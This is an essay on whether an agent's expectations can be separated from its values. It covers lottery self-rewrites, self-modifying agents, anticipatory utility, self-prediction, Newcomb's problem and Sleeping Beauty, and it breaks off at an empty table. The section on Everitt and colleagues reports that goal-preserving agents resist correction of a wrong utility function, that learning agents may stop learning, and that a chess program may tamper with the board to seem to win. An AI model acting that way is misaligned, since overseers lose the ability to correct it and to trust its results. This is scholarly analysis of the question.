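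In another LessWrong discussion, a contributor defended the idea that preferences are fixed by comparing them to a computer program. The program's code settles whether it will ever stop running, even if nobody can work out the answer. Similarly, a person's preferences might be completely settled even though she will never know all of them, and what looks like a change of values would be a discovery about preferences she already had. This fits someone who tries an oyster and learns that he dislikes it, but not the woman in the lottery case, who learns nothing to suggest that her losing selves matter less.

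Nesov's argument also applies only to her decision whether to agree to the alteration. Once it has happened, she still has to decide what to expect from tomorrow's draw, and knowing that she used to have other preferences doesn't help her do that.

Nesov also held that people can't edit their minds precisely enough to change what they anticipate. This is surely true of human brains at present, but it seems to be a limit of how brains happen to work, since a machine with a table of probabilities could quickly overwrite an entry.

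Another commenter imagined someone who buys a lottery ticket, resolves to care only about winners, and wakes up to find that she has lost. She is bewildered, because she remembers making the resolution and recognises herself as the person who made it. The commenter thought that people identify with their past selves because of how memory works, and that no abstract resolution about the future will change that. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes a scheme that needs no such resolution, in which a winner briefly makes a trillion copies of itself. This changes how many observers see a win but leaves everyone's values the same.

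The same commenter gave a reason for refusing that also applies to machines. An agent that maximises utility judges every action by its current utility function, including the action of adopting a new one. The rewrite leads the agent to buy a ticket worth −0.5 by its current values. The loss would be much worse if the seller knew about the rewrite and charged everything the agent owned.

But both designs will refuse for this reason. The agent with single weights hasn't changed them yet, so it too gives the winning worlds a weight of one in a million and values the rewrite at −0.5. Its refusal doesn't show that it has beliefs apart from its values.

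### Two priors that each approve of themselves

Yudkowsky described a related symmetry in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008). Someone who gives her lottery ticket one chance in a hundred million won't want to change that figure, because she would expect to do worse with any other. But someone born with a prior of 0.9 for winning would keep that figure for the same reason. Suppose each forecast is penalized by its squared error. The optimist expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 0.9 and about 0.9 for saying practically zero. The pessimist expects almost no penalty for saying practically zero and 0.81 for saying 0.9.

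Yudkowsky didn't conclude that the two priors are equally good. People working out the chance of winning a lottery are thinking about the balls, not their own minds, just as a calculator adding 2 and 3 isn't computing what it will display. If a cosmic ray made it display 6, two apples and three apples would still make five. An agent could compute what it wishes the probability were and get any answer it liked, but that answer wouldn't be the probability.

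On this account, the agent with single weights has stopped answering the question about the balls. A defender of the caring view will reply that the weights only ever measured how much the agent cared about each world, so they were never an answer to that question and can't have become inaccurate.

Watching the draws could break the deadlock, though Yudkowsky warned that this isn't a neutral test, because people need a prior to interpret the results. He added that some uncertainties have no long run, such as whether the ten trillionth digit of pi, which he believed nobody yet knew, is 4. A daily lottery does produce a record, and agents with almost any prior that gives the ordinary lottery some weight will draw the same conclusion from it. The single-weight agent needed only twelve losses to reach that conclusion.

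### If expectations stay fixed whatever an agent values

If researchers found that people's expectations never changed when their values did, that alone wouldn't show that belief is a separate kind of thing, because a designer can fix almost any part of a system. An engineer could lock a machine's table of utilities and leave its probabilities editable, so that its values never changed. The engineer could also lock the single weights of the other design, which would fix its predictions without giving it separate beliefs.

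What the expectations respond to matters more than their origin. If a woman's forecast of the lottery follows the record of past draws and ignores her hopes, she has a state that functions as a belief. Evolution may have given her that state, as Nesov argued, but it can still be distinct from her values, just as sight and hearing are distinct senses even though evolution produced both.

In the discussion of fixed preferences, one contributor observed that a designed agent can keep its preferences separate from its memory and planning, so we can ask how it would behave with the same knowledge but different preferences. These parts are probably less separate in people. Hunger, tiredness or a pleasant memory can affect what a person decides to value. If the parts of a mind influence each other this much, a change in values might well cause a change in expectations, even though the two changes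 are distinct.

### Which agents keep their goals

The commenter's claim that a maximiser would decline the rewrite depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out formally. At each step, their agent acts on the world and also selects the utility function it will use at the next step. The utility of a single step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions are not among the things it can edit. There are three ways it might value a plan:

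- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how its altered self would choose.

In their example, a chess program gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. Suppose it averages 0.5 a move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An average of 1 a move is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

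| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, since its future self will rate every move at 1. The realistic agent gets 0.5 for the move it makes while typing the command and 0.9 for all the poor moves that follow, so it doesn't use the bug. The ignorant agent sees no difference between replacing its goal and keeping it, so it might do either.

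Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. The hedonistic agent can do no better by its own standard than to set its utility to 1 forever. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. The theorems show that, for this to hold, an agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goals.

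So the lottery rewrite should tempt only a hedonistic agent, and such an agent doesn't need a lottery because it can give everything the highest possible utility.

The theorems can't settle whether belief and value are separate, because the model assumes they are. The model also assumes that an agent's changes to itself never affect what it observes, which rules out winning a lottery by caring about it. The result for realistic agents seems to cover edits to beliefs, since altered beliefs would affect the agent's later choices, and the agent judges those choices by its current beliefs.

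Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a goal is not always desirable. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, and an agent that is still learning what to value may modify itself so that it stops learning. The result also does not prevent the chess program from tampering with the board so that it appears to win.

The proof also assumes perfect reasoning. In 2020, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that the guarantee fails for agents that don't always choose the best action. Such agents can make errors when they modify themselves, and these errors can compound, making their performance exponentially worse. They also found that if an agent's only fault is an inaccurate model of the world, the resulting misalignment does not grow over time.

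### When a hopeful expectation is worth having

So far, expectations have mattered only as a guide to action, so the agent has had no reason to want a false one. But people also enjoy hope and suffer from dread. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, trace the first economic model of such feelings to George Akerlof and William Dickens, who in 1982 included people's beliefs among the things that give them utility. Akerlof and Dickens thought that people could influence their beliefs by persuading themselves, or by choosing sources likely to tell them what they want to hear.

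If a belief can be pleasant in itself, an agent whose values stay fixed may have a reason to change what it expects. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker developed this idea in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In their model, a person's well-being includes both what happens to her and her enjoyment of looking forward to it. She holds the beliefs that give her the most well-being on average, calculated with the true probabilities. Because she also acts on those beliefs, optimism makes her happier now but leads her to worse decisions.

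Suppose a farmer can plant any fraction x of her field with a crop that needs a dry summer. Planting costs her 500x², and the crop brings in 1,000x if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet. She does best by planting a fraction equal to the probability she assigns to a dry summer. The true probability is 0.5. Over the spring, she also gets enjoyment worth a fifth of the profit she expects.

| Her probability of a dry summer | Average profit | Enjoyment in spring | Total |
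|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (accurate) | 125.00 | 25.00 | 150.00 |
| 0.51 | 124.95 | 26.01 | 150.96 |
| 0.625 | 117.19 | 39.06 | 156.25 |
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 56.25 | 150.00 |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 81.00 | 126.00 |

Raising her probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 1 to her enjoyment and costs her only 0.05 in profit. Planting slightly too much loses very little profit, but the loss grows with the square of the error. Her total is highest at 0.625, and by 0.75 she is no better off than if she had been accurate.

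A lottery ticket can be worth buying for the same reason. A woman might get pleasure worth a fifth of what she expects to gain. If she believes that her chance of winning is one in a thousand, she expects to gain 499, which gives her 0.2 × 499 = 99.8 in pleasure, while she loses 0.5 on average by buying the ticket. Unlike the rewrite, this makes her better off by the values she already has, provided that the belief doesn't lead her to give up her job.

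The farmer's beliefs therefore depend partly on her values, but the two remain distinct in the model. We can calculate what she loses by being optimistic only by using a probability of 0.5 that doesn't depend on what she enjoys. She would probably also have to choose her optimism without noticing, since someone who knows that 0.625 is too high presumably doesn't believe it.

### Expectations that have to come true

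*Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) also lets people care about anticipation, but requires their expectations to be correct. A person's utility depends on what happens to her now, what she now expects, and what happens to her later. In a personal equilibrium, she correctly expects what she will later do, and that action is the best one for her given what she expected.

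One of Kőszegi's examples is a basketball player recovering from knee surgery. Suppose she values getting fit at 10, and the effort of training at −6 if she expected to train but −12 if she didn't, because pessimism has made her listless. If she expects to train, training leaves her 4 better off, so she trains, as she expected. If she expects not to train, training would leave her 2 worse off, so she stays at home, which is again what she expected.

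The agent would be happier as an optimist, but she can't decide to be one. In Kőszegi's model, her present self predicts what her later self will do, and the prediction has already affected her mood by the time her later self acts, so neither self chooses the expectation.

Two people with identical values can therefore correctly expect different things and behave differently as a result. This counts against any attempt to derive expectations from values alone. It gives the woman with the lottery ticket no reason to change what she expects, because her mood doesn't affect the draw.

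Kőszegi lists two other ways in which a concern for anticipation can affect behaviour. A dieter may want perfect self-control in future, but expecting to have it might lead her to splurge a little. An employee who is due a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000 may want to know which, even though she can't use the information, because she would rather not be disappointed on the day. Kőszegi proves that if someone's behaviour shows no self-fulfilling expectations, no inconsistency like the dieter's and no interest in information for its own sake, we can describe all her choices without mentioning anticipation. We couldn't tell from those choices whether her hopes mattered to her.

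### What people choose to find out

Eliaz and Spiegler find that the usual model doesn't support inferring what people would like to believe from the medical tests or newspapers they choose. In this model, a person updates correctly on whatever she learns and gets utility u(p) from ending up with belief p.

Suppose p is a patient's probability that she is healthy, and u is her utility. A hopeful patient has u = p², which rises as she becomes more confident that she is healthy. For a gloomy patient, u = p² − 2p, which falls as p rises, as if she would rather believe she is ill. Both patients start at p = 0.5, and a doctor offers them a perfectly accurate test.

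| | Utility without the test | Utility if ill | Utility if healthy | Average with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful patient | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gloomy patient | −0.75 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The patients gain equally from the test and would rank any other set of tests in the same order. Their utilities differ by 2p, and someone who updates correctly can't expect a test to raise or lower p on average, so the expected difference is the same whichever test she takes. Like Mr Smith's bets, the patients' choices fit opposite accounts of what they want.

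Some common behaviour is also hard to explain with the model. Eliaz and Spiegler cite research in which 46% of people who had given blood for a genetic test of susceptibility to breast cancer refused to learn the result. A patient might plausibly want accurate tests when she is fairly sure that she is healthy but avoid them when she is fairly sure that she is ill, and no function u can produce this pattern.

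We can see why by adding a follow-up test that she would take only after bad news. The two tests together are more informative than the first, so while she is confident, she should want both. But bad news from the first test would leave her fairly sure that she is ill, and then she would rather not know more. Other models, including an earlier one by Kőszegi, can explain why a patient with one starting belief avoids a test. The conflict appears when a single function has to account for her choices at every starting belief.

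Eliaz and Spiegler suggest three solutions. Economists could drop expected utility, let utility depend on a person's original belief as well as her final one, or stop assuming that people update correctly. They prefer the last, which would allow people's wishes to affect what they conclude from the evidence.

### Experiments on wishful thinking

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues looked for this effect in five experiments with 1,116 participants. The participants had to identify patterns, and they were less likely to do so correctly when a pattern could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. The bias was greater when the patterns were more ambiguous. Offering more money for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make a pattern clearer.

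The researchers found no such bias when the patterns could win people money. If people simply believed what they would like to be true, they should have seen the winning patterns too often. The difference suggests they were trying to escape dread. The result therefore gives little support to the example of the farmer in the table, who is optimistic because hope is pleasant.

When participants are paid for correct answers, each answer is also a small bet, so it may not show what they believe. Suppose a bonus for accuracy is worth half as much to someone who faces a shock. A participant who is 60% sure that she sees the shock pattern would value naming it at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of a bonus, and naming the safe pattern at 0.4. She would give the wrong answer even though she had read the pattern correctly. The experiments with monetary losses are less open to this explanation, since someone who has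 lost money will, if anything, value a bonus more.

If the bias does lie in people's beliefs, it shows that wishes influence beliefs, not that wishes are beliefs. The researchers could call an answer wrong only because the pattern on the screen did not depend on what the participant hoped.

### What would settle the question

We can test whether a particular agent's expectations are separate from its values by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could keep the evidence the same, give the agent something new to want or fear, and see whether its predictions change. They could then keep its wants and fears the same and change the evidence. If its predictions change with the evidence but not with its wants or fears, it has something that works as a separate belief. The experiments with shocks suggest that people only partly meet this standard. With a machine, researchers might also be able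 to inspect how it stores its predictions, which would avoid the difficulty of paying for honest answers.

These tests would not establish what the woman with the altered brain ought to expect. Suppose she had single weights and the superintelligence had left no weight on an ordinary lottery. Nearly all her successors would hold losing tickets, but they would hardly matter by her new weights. The losing draws show that she is wrong only if her successors count in proportion to how often they occur, and she could reply that counting them this way is just a way of caring about them. To answer her, we would need a reason for counting them this way that holds whether or not she cares about them.

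## Whether an agent can predict its own choice apart from its values

The woman with the lottery ticket can't affect the draw, so she can forecast it from past draws and leave her hopes aside. But whether she buys another ticket tomorrow depends on what she wants, so anyone who forecasts it has to consider her values. She can also make either forecast come true. If expectation and preference are hard to separate anywhere, they should be hard to separate when an agent predicts its own choice.

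### The case against probabilities for one's own options

Some philosophers respond by keeping such forecasts out of decision theory. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends much the same view. He allows other people to assign probabilities to the agent's choice, and the agent to assign them to choices she will make at other times.

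Spohn's simplest reason is that an agent doesn't use these probabilities in deciding. The walker with the umbrella needs the probability of rain and the value of each outcome, but not the probability that she will take the umbrella. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone lying in bed who judges that he will probably stay there. This judgment is no reason to stay. If he treated it as a reason to get up, he would have to abandon the prediction on which that reason was based.

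Spohn's ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own choices also covers the overall probability of anything that depends on those choices. Drèze's archer hits the target with probability 0.6 if he aims at it and 0.1 if he aims to one side. If he also put his overall probability of hitting at 0.35, we could infer that he thinks he will aim at the target with probability (0.35 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5. Spohn therefore lets the archer keep the two conditional probabilities, which are all he needs to choose his aim, but not the overall one. Beliefs and values remain separate inputs on this view, but the agent's beliefs leave out the overall probability of anything his values will decide.

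### Betting on one's own order

Spohn and Levi also argue from bets. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility, and a bookmaker offers her two bets that she will order red. The prices and payouts come from *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002), which reconstructs Spohn's argument to criticise it.

| Price | Payout if she orders red | Net gain from winning | Net gain less the 4 she loses by giving up white | Does she bet? |
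|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | No |

Each bet costs two thirds of its payout. If the bets were on rain, she would want both when she thought rain more than two-thirds likely, and neither when she thought it less likely. But she takes the larger bet on red and refuses the smaller one, because only the larger one pays enough to make her order red. The bookmaker can infer from her answers roughly how much she prefers white, but not how likely she thought she was to order red.

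In Levi's version, the bet is on the option she already prefers. If a bet pays 10 when she orders white, she should be willing to pay 9.99 for it, however slight her preference, since she can order white and collect. Levi puts the fair price at the full 10, so if the price measured her belief, she would be certain of ordering white. Levi also holds that an option is not open to someone who is certain she won't take it. Red would then not be open to her, and the rule "choose the best option" would have nothing to exclude. Levi gives up probabilities for her own choices to keep the rule useful.

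Mr Smith's bets on his wife's survival mixed his beliefs with his values, but the diner's bets reveal only her values. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that a bet on an act just adds a reward to that act. They find the same idea in Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that an act under consideration is not "an intellectual problem", though he allowed that a person can wonder whether she will manage to keep something up in future.

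### What the bets fail to prove

Rabinowicz agrees that no betting price measures the diner's belief, but denies that this means she has no belief. Offering her a bet changes the thing she is betting on. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes the same effect in a case that involves no choice. A man who falls asleep every night is confident that he will do so tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he might lie awake until five in the morning. The bet would be a poor guide to what he believed before anyone offered it.

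The argument may also rule out probabilities that Levi accepts. A bet on what the diner will order next week gives her a reason to order it, yet Levi agrees that she can have a probability for that order.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem. The diner agrees to trade a bet on red at a fixed price before she knows whether she will buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 15 and her probability of ordering red is 0.4. At a price of 6, she would break even on average whether she bought or sold, because 0.4 × 15 = 6. At a price of 7, she would lose 1 on average by buying. If she judges the deal by the worse of the two cases, she will agree only to a price of 6, and dividing that by the payout of 15 gives her probability of 0.4. The deal doesn't tempt her towards either wine, because she doesn't know which result would pay her.

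Rabinowicz concedes that this would rarely work in practice, since people usually have some idea which side of a bet they will get. The approach also assumes that the payout is worth the same to her with either wine, much as Savage's method did.

Levi replies that a diner who considers a bet that she will order red separately from the order itself no longer treats the order as her choice. If she is choosing now, "take the bet and order white" is one of her options, and she has no reason to doubt she can carry it out. Levi's reply is reasonable for a choice that takes a moment, but people can deliberate for weeks. Hájek imagines someone weighing two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000. She hasn't decided, but she can sensibly think she is now more likely to go there.

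She may even need a numerical probability that she will take the job. Suppose she can reserve a flat near that university for £200, and doing so will save her £500 if she takes the job. Reserving it makes sense if her probability of taking the job is above 0.4. Levi could say that she can assign this probability because taking the job is a later choice. But then the ban applies only at the moment of choosing, when she has hardly any use for a forecast.

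Hájek also questions the claim that certainty about choosing well would leave nothing to decide. Someone can be sure that she will pick the best option without yet knowing which one it is, and that is why she deliberates. A diner who likes two wines equally and lets a fair coin decide should surely assign a probability of ½ to choosing each.

### The deliberator's standpoint

Hájek objects that the ban makes an agent's probabilities for her own choices vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, although she has learned nothing to justify either change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in a person's probabilities are common. In their example, a detective was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she learned something new at lunch and is still working out what to think. It would be misleading to report that she is now 75% confident.

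Liu and Price find a deeper reason in work by the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look at the sky, not into your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you consider what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks every morning whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to want it tomorrow. He keeps predicting that he will want it and then not ordering it, so she can fairly tell him he is bad at predicting himself. But if she asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

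On this account, people know what they are about to do by deciding, not by weighing evidence about themselves. Liu and Price add that much of the dispute is about words. The guest might remember yesterday's forecast, or carry a phone that predicts his breakfasts, and it makes no important difference whether we call either prediction his credence. They also argue that the philosopher James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, accepts most of its substance. Joyce thinks agents have beliefs about their own acts, but that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

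Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. For Vavova, the puzzle is whether a deliberating agent can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. This could be a problem even if the agent has a probability for every option.

### Being certain of a decision one hasn't made

Hieronymi argues that such evidence is often harmless, and that philosophers have missed this because they concentrate on cases where people predict that they will act badly. Suppose you are thinking about adopting a child. A close friend is confident that you will, and you trust her judgement of you so much that you become confident too. Even though you are confident, you still have to decide, because you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as she expects you to, and your confidence doesn't prevent you from deciding.

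Hieronymi distinguishes the question of what you will do from the question of what to do. If you are considering adopting a child, a friend's judgement is evidence about whether you will, while the child's needs and your own bear on whether to do it. Levi would say that if you are certain you will adopt, refusing is no longer open to you. Hieronymi replies that the adoption can be certain and still depend on your decision. An outcome can also be uncertain when you have no influence over it, as when a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do.

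This example is good evidence that expectation and preference are separate, even when they concern the same act. Your friend used her knowledge of your values to predict your choice, but you accepted her prediction on trust. If you learned that she is often wrong about you, you would become less confident that you will adopt the child, but you would still want to just as much.

### Planning around one's own failings

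People also predict that they will act against their better judgement. In one of White's examples, you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but you usually end up saying something cruel when you talk. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −20 and an email 4, and you think there is a 30% chance that you would stay kind. Calling is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, so you should send the email. You treat your future conduct much as the walker treats the weather. Levi's ban doesn't apply here, because you are deciding whether to call, not yet what to say.

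The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that this evades responsibility, because what you say to your mother is up to you. White answers that you can accept full responsibility for any cruelty while admitting that a resolution made now might not last until the call.

But White doesn't think that people may always use self-predictions in this way. Suppose Pierre has heard a friend's secret and expects to let it slip eventually. Keeping it for good is worth 10, telling it now to impress a popular crowd is worth 2, and telling it later is worth 0. If he has only a 10% chance of keeping it, trying to keep it has an expected value of 1, so he does better by telling it now. White considers this a betrayal and proposes that people may not use their own expected failings to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were better people. White does accept Pierre telling the secret now if he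 does it because telling it later would do much more harm.

The usual formula multiplies probabilities by values, whatever the probabilities are about. If White is right, a forecast of one's own wrongdoing also affects which values one may count. Belief and value would then be distinct inputs that can't always be combined this way.

### Newcomb's problem

In the cases so far, an agent's forecast of herself affected only her own plans. In Newcomb's problem, which Nesov used to explain logical control, her forecast also bears on how much money is in front of her. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and the open box holds $1,000 either way. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both.

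Evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, ranks an act by how good the news of it would be. If she takes only the closed box, it probably contains the million, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory ranks an act by what it would bring about. The predictor has already either put the million in the closed box or left it empty, so the agent uses the same probability, m, that the million is there whichever act she considers. Taking only the closed box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The value of m depends on her probability of taking only the closed box. If that probability is 0.5, m is 0.5, and if it is 0.1, m is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108.

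| | Evidential value | Causal value, if she is 50% sure she will take one box | Causal value, if she is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $990,000 | $500,000 | $108,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $109,000 |

An evidential agent calculates the expected value of each act by supposing that she performs it, so the result doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to perform it. A causal agent's expected values do depend on this, although here taking both boxes always has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one.

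Levi doesn't regard this as a proper decision problem. He takes the story to specify how likely the agent is to take one box given that the predictor expected it. To work out how likely the prediction is given her act, we need a probability for the prediction, and that implies a probability for her act. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor expected her to take one box, her probability of doing so must be 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. But as Rabinowicz points out, evidential theory needs only the probabilities of consequences given acts. If the story supplies these directly, as with the 99% above, an evidential agent doesn't need a probability for her own act.

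An example in Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* shows more clearly where the two theories disagree. Two boxes each hold $100 if an infallible predictor expected you to choose the left one, and $10 if it expected you to choose the right. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box rather than the right, while a causal agent has no preference. Gallow, who defends causal theory, thinks the left box is tempting because people confuse control over what they should believe with control over what is in the boxes. As you lean towards the left, you gain good reason to expect $100, but the contents don't change. Anyone who accepts Nesov's broader notion of control will disagree, because it implies that the contents depend on the decision.

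### Three kinds of preference

"Preference" also means different things in these theories. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz distinguishes evidential preference, causal preference and a third kind, which choices are most likely to reveal. In Schwarz's example, a highly reliable predictor has already predicted which of three options an agent will choose.

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
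|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| **Choose C** | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If the predictor is almost never wrong, the news that she has chosen A, B or C is worth about 5, 10 or 9 respectively, so she evidentially prefers B. Her causal preference depends on how probable she thinks each prediction is. If her probabilities that A, B and C were predicted are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then A is worth 4.3, B 8.8 and C 8.5, so she causally prefers B too. In general, she causally prefers B to A whenever her probability that C was predicted is above 1/11.

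Yet Schwarz argues that a rational agent would choose A. As she leans towards B, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected B, in which case A pays 11 and B pays 10. If she leans towards C, B starts to look better. But if she becomes certain that she will choose A, she gains nothing by switching, because A and C both pay 5 and B pays 4. Schwarz thinks her deliberation should end there. The tie with C makes this stopping point less secure. If she were 99% confident that the predictor expected A and 1% confident that it expected C, C would be slightly better than A.

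If Schwarz is right, she ends up choosing an option she ranked last in both of the other senses. Her expectation of her own choice changed, while her values, the numbers in the table, stayed the same. An economist who saw her choose A and assumed her probabilities had stayed the same would draw the wrong conclusions about what she believes or wants. Schwarz doesn't know whether anyone could recover her probabilities and utilities from this third kind of preference, which breaks some of the usual axioms.

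### What would decide between these views

A causal agent facing Schwarz's predictor must assign a probability to its having expected C, which is nearly the same as assigning a probability to her choosing C. If such situations are possible and causal theory handles them correctly, Spohn's ban must be dropped. Belief and value could still be separate inputs, but the agent's beliefs would keep changing as she worked out what to do, so she couldn't settle them first and then apply her values. If Levi is right that these are not proper decision problems, the ban is much easier to accept.

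Researchers could also test whether people's forecasts of their own choices are more than reports of what they currently want. They could ask people in the middle of a decision how likely they are to choose each option, then show some of them a record of how they had acted in similar situations, and ask again. If the record changed the forecasts but not what people said they wanted, the forecasts would be beliefs separate from those wants. If both changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the record might also have given people reasons to choose differently.

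Some people may be unable to forecast their own choices correctly at all. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, suggests that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information and even if the agent never acts at random. Suppose a man orders white wine whenever someone shows him a forecast that he will probably order red, and otherwise orders red. Any forecast he sees will be wrong, though one in a sealed envelope might be right. For Kőszegi's injured basketball player, by contrast, either forecast would have come true.

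## Whether choices about copies reveal belief or concern

A diner who predicts that she will order white wine soon finds out whether she was right, because only one future version of her will check the prediction. If someone copied her, or woke her twice and erased her memory in between, several versions of her might check it and get different results. Her choices about what happens to them might show what she expects to experience, or only how much she cares about each of them.

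### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known case, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000, involves memory loss rather than copying. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

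"Halfers" answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halfer** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Thirder** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

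Now suppose the researchers tell her it is Monday. They could have waited until Monday night to toss the coin, so 1/2 seems the only sensible probability for heads. A thirder who conditionalises gets this answer, but a halfer who does the same gets (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. But the thirder must explain why Beauty's probability of heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight when nothing has surprised her.

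Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter, because a Beauty who always guesses tails will be right in two thirds of her awakenings but in only half of the experiments. Neither side seems to have made a mistake in arithmetic, since *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (Barlow, 2024) compares the main answers within the standard axioms of probability.

### What Beauty would pay for a coupon

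Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the dispute by asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she decides the most she will pay for a coupon, £x. She can't tell her awakenings apart, so she knows she will make the same choice each time.

If the coin lands tails, she will therefore buy two coupons or none. A Beauty who adds up the gains of her awakenings values buying at

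½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

and she buys at any price below 2/3. A Beauty who thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, and cares about their average gain, values buying at

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she buys only below 1/2. At a price of 60p, the two make opposite choices.

| | If heads | If tails | Expected value | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adds up gains** | −60p | +80p | +10p | Yes |
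| **Averages gains** | −60p | +40p | −10p | No |

The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but neither uses a probability that today is Monday. Each uses only the coin's probability of 1/2, the price, and a rule for combining gains. So Armstrong's method still requires a belief about the coin, but not one about which day it is. If both women thought the coin had a 0.8 chance of landing tails, the most they would pay would rise to about 89p for the first and 80p for the second.

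The averaging Beauty's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she also counts eight people who take no part in the experiment, the average covers nine people after heads and ten after tails. She is indifferent when x/9 = 2(1 − x)/10, which gives a price of about 64p. The coin and her awakenings have not changed, so it would be strange to say that caring about eight strangers had made her more confident of tails.

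The same reasoning applies to copies. Suppose a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Nobody existed on Sunday to plan for them. Armstrong argues that they should choose as if somebody had existed then and made a plan, because a Beauty who had forgotten Sunday wouldn't pay to remember it before deciding about the coupon.

Selfish copies are harder to analyze because their limit depends on what they count as the self. Suppose the two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and the machine is equally likely to create either after heads. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses x in a quarter of cases and gains 1 − x in half of all cases, so her limit is 2/3. If she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, she loses x in half of all cases and gains 1 − x in the other half, so her limit is 1/2.

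Armstrong applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection to thirders. Suppose physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" who reasons like a thirder announces that the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more likely, and will bet at those odds before physicists have done the experiment. But if each universe contains philosophers in proportion to its size, one who adds up the winnings of all the philosophers would accept the same bet while thinking the two universes equally likely, because the bet would pay far more philosophers in the larger one.

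### From a price to a belief

In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that even if we know Beauty adds up her gains, we can't infer her probability from her price unless we also know which decision theory she uses. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent treats her choice in any other awakening as fixed, while an evidential agent treats buying now as evidence that she buys in the other awakening too. Here are the highest prices she would pay for Armstrong's coupon in each case.

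| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
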